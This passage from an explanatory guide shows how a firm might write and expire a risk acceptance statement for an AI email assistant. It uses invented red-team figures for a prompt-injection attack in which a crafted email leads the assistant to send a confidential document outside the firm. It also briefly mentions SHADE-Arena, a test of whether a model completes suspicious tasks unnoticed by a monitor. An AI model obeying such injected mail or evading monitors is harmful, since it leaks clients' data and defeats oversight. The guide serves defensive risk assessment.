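|---|---|---|---|
| Harm below a fixed limit | The firm sets the limit as a risk criterion before the assessment | Strong fit: compares the limit with the expected loss or the loss exceedance curve | The top claim is that harm, or added harm, is below the limit |
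| As low as reasonably practicable | Strong fit: the firm keeps treating the risk until the next measure is grossly disproportionate | Estimates the loss that each measure prevents | Needs a claim that no reasonable measure remains, with reasons for each rejected one |
| No worse than before | The firm assesses the old arrangement as well | Needs a second analysis with the same kinds of attack | Strong fit: a claim about uplift from a stated baseline |
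| Attack costs more than it gains | Informs the likelihood | Informs the number of attacks, but has no entry for the attacker's profit | Effort curves supply evidence of the cost |
| More protection costs more than it saves | Helps the firm choose between treatments | Strong fit: compares costs and losses in money | Weak fit, since the claim concerns spending and not safety |
| Worst outcome is tolerable | The firm sets a limit on consequences alone | Uses the largest plausible loss and leaves out frequency | Strong fit: claims about permissions, with tests of each limit as evidence |

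## Writing the statement and setting when it lapses

The email firm's limit for the assistant is a 5% chance per year of losing $1 million or more, and the firm has estimates to compare with that limit. The manager needs the limit and the estimates on a single page, with enough detail to see where the assessors might be wrong. The test logs and calculations can go in an appendix.

### A one-page form

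| Field | What the assessors write |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Who attacks, by what route, and what harm follows |
| Safeguards assumed | Each control that has to stay in place for the estimate to hold |
| Likelihood | The chance of the harm over a stated period, with a range |
| Harm | The size of the loss, with a range, and who else it would hurt |
| Tested | The version, the attacks, the number of tries and the hours of expert work |
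| Not tested | The routes, attackers and safeguards that the red team didn't cover |
| Input that matters most | The estimate that would change the answer most if it were wrong |
| Options | What each choice would do to the risk, and what it would cost |
| Criterion | The limit the firm set beforehand, and whether the whole range meets it |
| Decision | What the risk owner chose, with a name and a date |
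| Expiry | A date, and the events that end the acceptance sooner |

Each safeguard on the list needs a named person who would notice if it stopped working.

Assessors are most likely to be vague about what they didn't test. They may write "testing was not exhaustive," which is true of every red team. Naming a specific gap, such as "nobody tried calendar invitations," lets the manager request that test.

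The assessors vary each input across its range while holding the others fixed, to see which matters most. The refined email's success rate, which took the red team 40 hours to obtain, could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. This range hardly affects the chance of a loss, because at either end at least one of ten independent tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. The result depends mostly on the number of targeted campaigns a year, which the assessors guessed could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2. Across that range, the chance of a loss rises from 0.5% to 9.5%.

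The options are on the page because a manager who sees a single risk figure can only say yes or no to it.

### The email assistant's statement

The figures below are invented, like the firm, and the likelihoods come from its FAIR analysis.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An outsider with no account at the firm prepares an attack on a copy of the assistant, then emails it to staff. The assistant sends out a confidential document, and someone outside the firm reads it. |
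| Safeguards assumed | The assistant can send documents, or text from them, only to approved addresses. This applies to every channel, including calendar invitations. The firm's existing checks on outgoing mail stay on. |
| Likelihood | About 2.5% in a year, or 25 in every 1,000 firms like this one. The range is 0.5% to 9.5%. Confidence in these figures is low, because the firm has no records of targeted campaigns. |
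| Harm | About $1 million for a typical loss, with a 90% range of $50,000 to $20 million. Clients could suffer further harm that these figures leave out. |
| Tested | The current version, with the outgoing-mail limit off. Emails written without feedback extracted a document in 3.0% of 1,000 attempts. Experts needed 40 hours to develop an email that did so in 12 of 20 fresh runs. |
| Not tested | The outgoing-mail limit itself, which the assessors estimate will prevent nine losses in ten. Human confirmation of outside messages. Dishonest employees, stolen accounts, and sensitive documents that nobody marked as confidential. |
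| Input that matters most | The number of targeted campaigns a year. The best guess is 0.5, and the range is 0.1 to 2. |
| Options | Release without the limit: 22% (5% to 63%). Release with the limit, for $60,000 a year: 2.5% (0.5% to 9.5%). Release with the limit and a block on the most sensitive folders, for $110,000 a year: 1.2% (0.25% to 4.9%). Refuse: no risk from the assistant, and no benefit. |
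| Criterion | No more than a 5% chance a year of losing $1 million or more. The best guess meets this. The estimate exceeds it if more than about one targeted campaign arrives each year. |
| Decision | The manager approves release to all 2,000 staff on 1 January 2027 with the outgoing-mail limit, provided that the red team first makes 30 varied attempts to get past the limit and all of them fail. The folder block stays ready for use. |
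| Expiry | 1 July 2027. Earlier if the model, its tools or its data access change, if someone publishes an attack that works on the assistant, if a document leaks, if the firm detects a second targeted campaign, or if an assumption above proves wrong. |

The statement includes the condition about 30 attempts because the 2.5% depends on a safeguard that nobody has attacked. If all 30 fail, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the limit's failure rate at about 10%, the figure the assessors assumed. The test is strict, since a limit that let one attempt in ten through would fail it 96% of the time. The attempts have to differ, because 30 copies of one email would test only that email.

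A more cautious manager would switch on the folder block immediately, which keeps the whole range below 5%. Waiting is defensible because about 95% of targeted campaigns should fail with the limit in place, so if somebody is watching for failed attacks, the firm will probably see one before it suffers a loss.

### Three poor versions

The assessors could have given the manager a much shorter statement based on the same work.

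The statement "ASR 3%, risk low" would probably lead the manager to release the assistant without paying $60,000 a year for the limit. The 3% is correct for emails written without feedback, but the yearly chance of a targeted loss is 22% if the limit is not in place. The manager also can't check "low" against a 5% threshold, and neither can anyone else.

"No critical findings" would mislead a manager deciding whether to pay for more testing. The red team could truthfully write it after the first 1,000 attempts if it reserved "critical" for flaws that let an attacker take over a server. The manager would then see little reason to fund the further 40 hours of expert work that revealed the email that succeeds 60% of the time. The phrase also omits how long the team tested.

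The statement "Cannot be fully mitigated, accepted" would distort the choice between options. David C makes a good case that the risk cannot be fully mitigated. But the statement applies equally to an assistant with no safeguards and to one with a limit that prevents nine losses in ten, so it gives the manager no reason to prefer the second. A nervous manager might refuse a useful product on the same evidence. The acceptance also has no end date, so whoever inherits the system in three years will see that someone signed it and have no reason to reopen the question.

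### Words and numbers

Assessors often prefer words such as "low" or "unlikely" because a number can look more precise than the evidence behind it. Psychologists have tested how readers interpret such words, using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The IPCC gives each of its likelihood phrases a probability range, such as more than 90% for "very likely".

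Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, another could also open a table of definitions, and two more saw a numerical range beside each phrase. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as below 10%, but the median reading was 33% without numbers in the sentence and 17% with them.

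The assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because the first 79 volunteers could only join a group without numbers in the text. But the result has held up in much larger samples. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than intended, and adding numbers brought their readings closer to the official ranges.

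Two later experiments used intelligence agencies' scales. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested sentences from US intelligence reports on 924 members of the public. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people a forecast about civilians in danger, using NATO's scale. The table shows how often a reader's best estimate fell inside the intended range.

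| Experiment | Words without numbers beside them | Words with numbers beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, IPCC scale | 47% | 59% |
| Wintle and colleagues, US intelligence scale | 59% | 82% |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO scale | 40% | 69% |

A table of definitions elsewhere in the document is a poor substitute for putting the numbers in the sentence. When Wintle and colleagues offered people such a table, only 47% opened it. The best estimates of the group offered the table were inside the intended range 64% of the time, compared with 82% for people who saw the numbers in the sentence. The 40% figure from the NATO experiment came from readers who had all seen the definitions shortly before.

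Mandel and Irwin also tested numbers alone, which did as well as numbers combined with words, at 69%. Budescu recommends using both, partly because readers differ in which they prefer. A risk statement needs the number and can also include the word.

Words can also make a small risk look large. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, they estimated the probability of a side effect at 18.0% when the information called it "rare" and at 2.1% when it gave the numerical equivalent. "Risk low" could therefore lead one manager to approve the assistant and another to refuse it.

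These experiments measured whether readers inferred the intended number, and few of the readers were managers. Evidence about what people do with the number is weaker. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles on health information and found much stronger evidence that the format changes perceptions than that it changes behavior.

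### The US intelligence standard

US intelligence analysts also write for people who must act on uncertain evidence. They follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Several of its rules suit a risk statement. Analysts have to state the assumptions on which an argument depends and explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong. Where appropriate, they list indicators that would change the judgment. They also explain how a new judgment differs from the previous one, which the email firm's assessors should do whenever they renew the statement.

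Another rule forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence depends on the evidence behind that estimate. A manager who reads "low confidence of a leak" could easily think a leak is unlikely, when the assessors meant that they don't know much about it. The email statement therefore gives the two in separate sentences.

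The standard's probability scale is less suitable. It has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). The firm's 2.5% would become "almost no chance", a strange description of a $1 million loss expected once in 40 years. A company with ten such risks would expect a loss every four years on average. The option with the folder block, at 1.2%, falls in the same band, so two of the manager's choices would get the same label despite their different risks.

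Analysts may not use the scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the scale, and proposes four broader bands. That is one person's experience, and broader bands would make the problem with small risks worse. The Defense Intelligence Agency already tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines in a January 1976 experiment, and the CIA has published a history of it.

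### Frequencies, ranges and layout

The email statement gives its likelihood both as 2.5% and as 25 in 1,000 because the two can feel different. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 700 people in the UK rated five risks of dying from the disease, from 0.1% to 20%. Some saw the risks as percentages and others as a number in 1,000. With no other information, people rated every risk higher when it was given as a number in 1,000. When they could also see the average risks for men of different ages, the difference was significant only for the 1% risk. Freeman and colleagues recommend relying mainly on percentages and adding a frequency for balance.

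Frequencies should have the same denominator for every option, because 25 in 1,000 and 12 in 1,000 are easier to compare than 1 in 40 and 1 in 83. The review by Ancker and colleagues also found moderate to strong evidence that the "1 in X" format itself affects how probable something seems.

A description can outweigh the number. Participants in the COVID-19 experiment who saw deliberately mismatched information rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old with two health conditions as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old. They may have disbelieved figures that contradicted what they knew. Even so, a red team that gives the manager a live demonstration of a merger plan being stolen should present the estimates for each option beside it, because the manager may otherwise remember only the theft.

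In the 2009 IPCC experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges in their answers. Readers will therefore probably believe an assessor who narrows a range to look competent.

But a range doesn't always make a figure seem uncertain. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people who saw a current statistic with a numerical range rated it as no more uncertain than people who saw no sign of uncertainty, while those who read about the uncertainty in words rated it as more uncertain. This is a reason to add a sentence explaining the range, as the email statement does by mentioning the missing records.

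Some evidence also supports using a table. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a randomized trial, readers understood medical information better in a table than in prose with the same content. Six weeks later, readers of the table scored 29.8% on a recall test and readers of the prose scored 27.7%. Both scores are low, so the manager should have the page at hand when the subject comes up again.

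### What ends an acceptance

An acceptance should end when an event makes one of its entries unreliable, even if nothing has gone wrong.

| Event | Why the estimate may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The date passes | Attackers' tools have improved, and the tests are old |
| The vendor releases a new model version | The success rates belong to the old version, and the new one could be weaker |
| The assistant gains a tool or a data source | It can now cause harm that the scenario doesn't include |
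| Someone publishes a working attack | Attackers no longer need 40 hours of expert work, so more of them can try |
| A document leaks | A safeguard has failed, and the firm has its first real evidence of frequency and cost |
| An assumption proves wrong | The estimate was never right |

A wrong assumption is the easiest of these to miss, because the system doesn't change when somebody discovers it. If one in three targeted attackers could get around the outgoing-mail limit through calendar invitations, the yearly chance of a loss would have been 9.5% since the release.

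Anthropic has published such conditions for a much larger risk, that its model might sabotage the company's work. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists several developments that would invalidate its conclusion. One is a model scoring above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete suspicious tasks without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 scored 18%. Another is fewer than 25 technical staff having meaningful visibility into a model's behavior. The numerical conditions are especially useful because an outsider with the data could check them.

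The firm also has to decide what happens to the assistant when an acceptance ends, because otherwise the assistant will keep running. The firm could stop the assistant from sending anything outside the firm until the manager signs a new statement. The hypothetical developer in Clymer's safety case allows itself a month to correct a problem, but that would be too slow here because a single email can cause the loss.

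If the triggers go off too often, staff will start to treat the rule as a formality. A firm whose vendor changes the model every month can't afford 40 hours of expert testing each time. A workable compromise is to repeat the cheap automated tests after every change, and to bring back the experts after a major release or when the automated results get worse.

### Updating after a quiet year

Suppose the firm had released the assistant without the limit, expecting 0.25 targeted losses a year, and a year passed without one. That would not show that the assessors had exaggerated. If their estimate was exactly right, the chance of a year without a targeted loss was e^(−0.25), or 78%. Even at one loss a year, the top of their range, it was 37%.

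A simple way to update the estimate is to treat it as past experience (in statistical terms, a gamma prior for a Poisson rate). An estimate of 0.25 losses a year then counts as one loss in four years. A year without a loss makes it one in five years, or 0.20, and the yearly chance of a loss falls from 22% to 18%. A year with one loss makes it two in five years, or 0.40, and the chance rises to 33%. Assessors who were more confident at the start could count the estimate as two losses in eight years, and a year without a loss would then lower it only to 0.22.

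With the limit in place, a year without losses provides almost no evidence. The firm expects only 0.025 targeted losses a year, so it has a 97.5% chance of a year with none.

Counting campaigns is much more informative than counting losses, because the number of campaigns is the most important unknown and most campaigns fail. At two campaigns a year, the top of the range, a firm that detects every campaign has a 14% chance of seeing none in one year and a 2% chance of seeing none in two. If it detects only half, the chances rise to 37% and 14%.

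The same method explains why the statement expires at the second campaign. The starting estimate of 0.5 campaigns a year counts as one campaign in two years. If the firm detects one campaign in the first six months, the estimate rises to two in 2.5 years, or 0.8 a year, and the chance of a loss rises to 3.9%. A second campaign in those six months raises the estimate to three in 2.5 years, or 1.2 a year, and the chance of a loss to 5.8%, which is above the limit. The folder block would then lower the chance to about 3%.

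### Watching for failed attacks and testing again

The firm can detect campaigns only if it records attacks that fail. The most useful records are of messages that the outgoing-mail limit blocked and times when the assistant opened a confidential document soon after reading outside mail. Somebody has to read these records, because a blocked message means an attack got through every other step.

The firm can also use these records to check the forecast, which implies that about three opportunistic campaigns a year will get the assistant to try to send a document. If the assessors are right, there is only a 5% chance of a year with none. If that happens, the firm should first test its logging by sending a harmless attack of its own, and lower the forecast only if the logs are working.

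The firm needs two kinds of test to show how a new version of the assistant would respond to attacks that nobody has sent yet, which monitoring doesn't show. The first uses a fixed set of attacks, here the original 40 scenarios with 25 tries each. Because the attacks stay the same, a change in the results must come from the assistant, its settings or chance. Having its own set also lets the firm keep comparing versions if the vendor changes what it reports. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic stopped publishing its results for direct prompt injection in February 2026, which makes comparisons between years harder.

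A small change in results on a fixed set of scenarios is weak evidence that the system has changed. Suppose attacks originally succeeded at least once in six of the 40 scenarios. With a new version, they never succeed in three of those six, and they still fail in the other 34. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all three would be improvements one time in eight.

The second kind of test is fresh attacks by people free to try anything. If the old refined email fails 20 times out of 20 on a new version, the firm knows that this email no longer works well, but not whether another 40 hours of work would produce a replacement.

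### Reports from outsiders

An outsider may find the next working attack before the firm does and not know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and consulted 49 experts. They found that even experienced researchers often didn't know which system to use. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. There is little evidence that developers share reports with each other, even when the same flaw could affect several models.

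FLARE-AI is their open-source alternative. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they must take to the appropriate authorities instead. Their answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are compulsory. The system then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. The system doesn't store reports by default, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of unfixed flaws.

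It is too early to know how well this works. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers but leave to future research whether it affects the number of reports or how quickly recipients deal with them. Several organizations have committed to connecting their systems to it.

For the email firm, the main gap is that such reports go to developers and coordinators, not to every company that uses the model. The firm should follow the public databases, publish an address where outsiders can report problems with its own setup, and ask its vendor to pass on relevant reports. It needs to know the affected model, the version and the means of access to compare them with the "tested" entry in its statement. It also needs to know whether the attack is already public, since that is one of the statement's expiry triggers. Only two of the 12 forms, those of Google and the coordination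 centre CERT, include a question about whether the attack is public.
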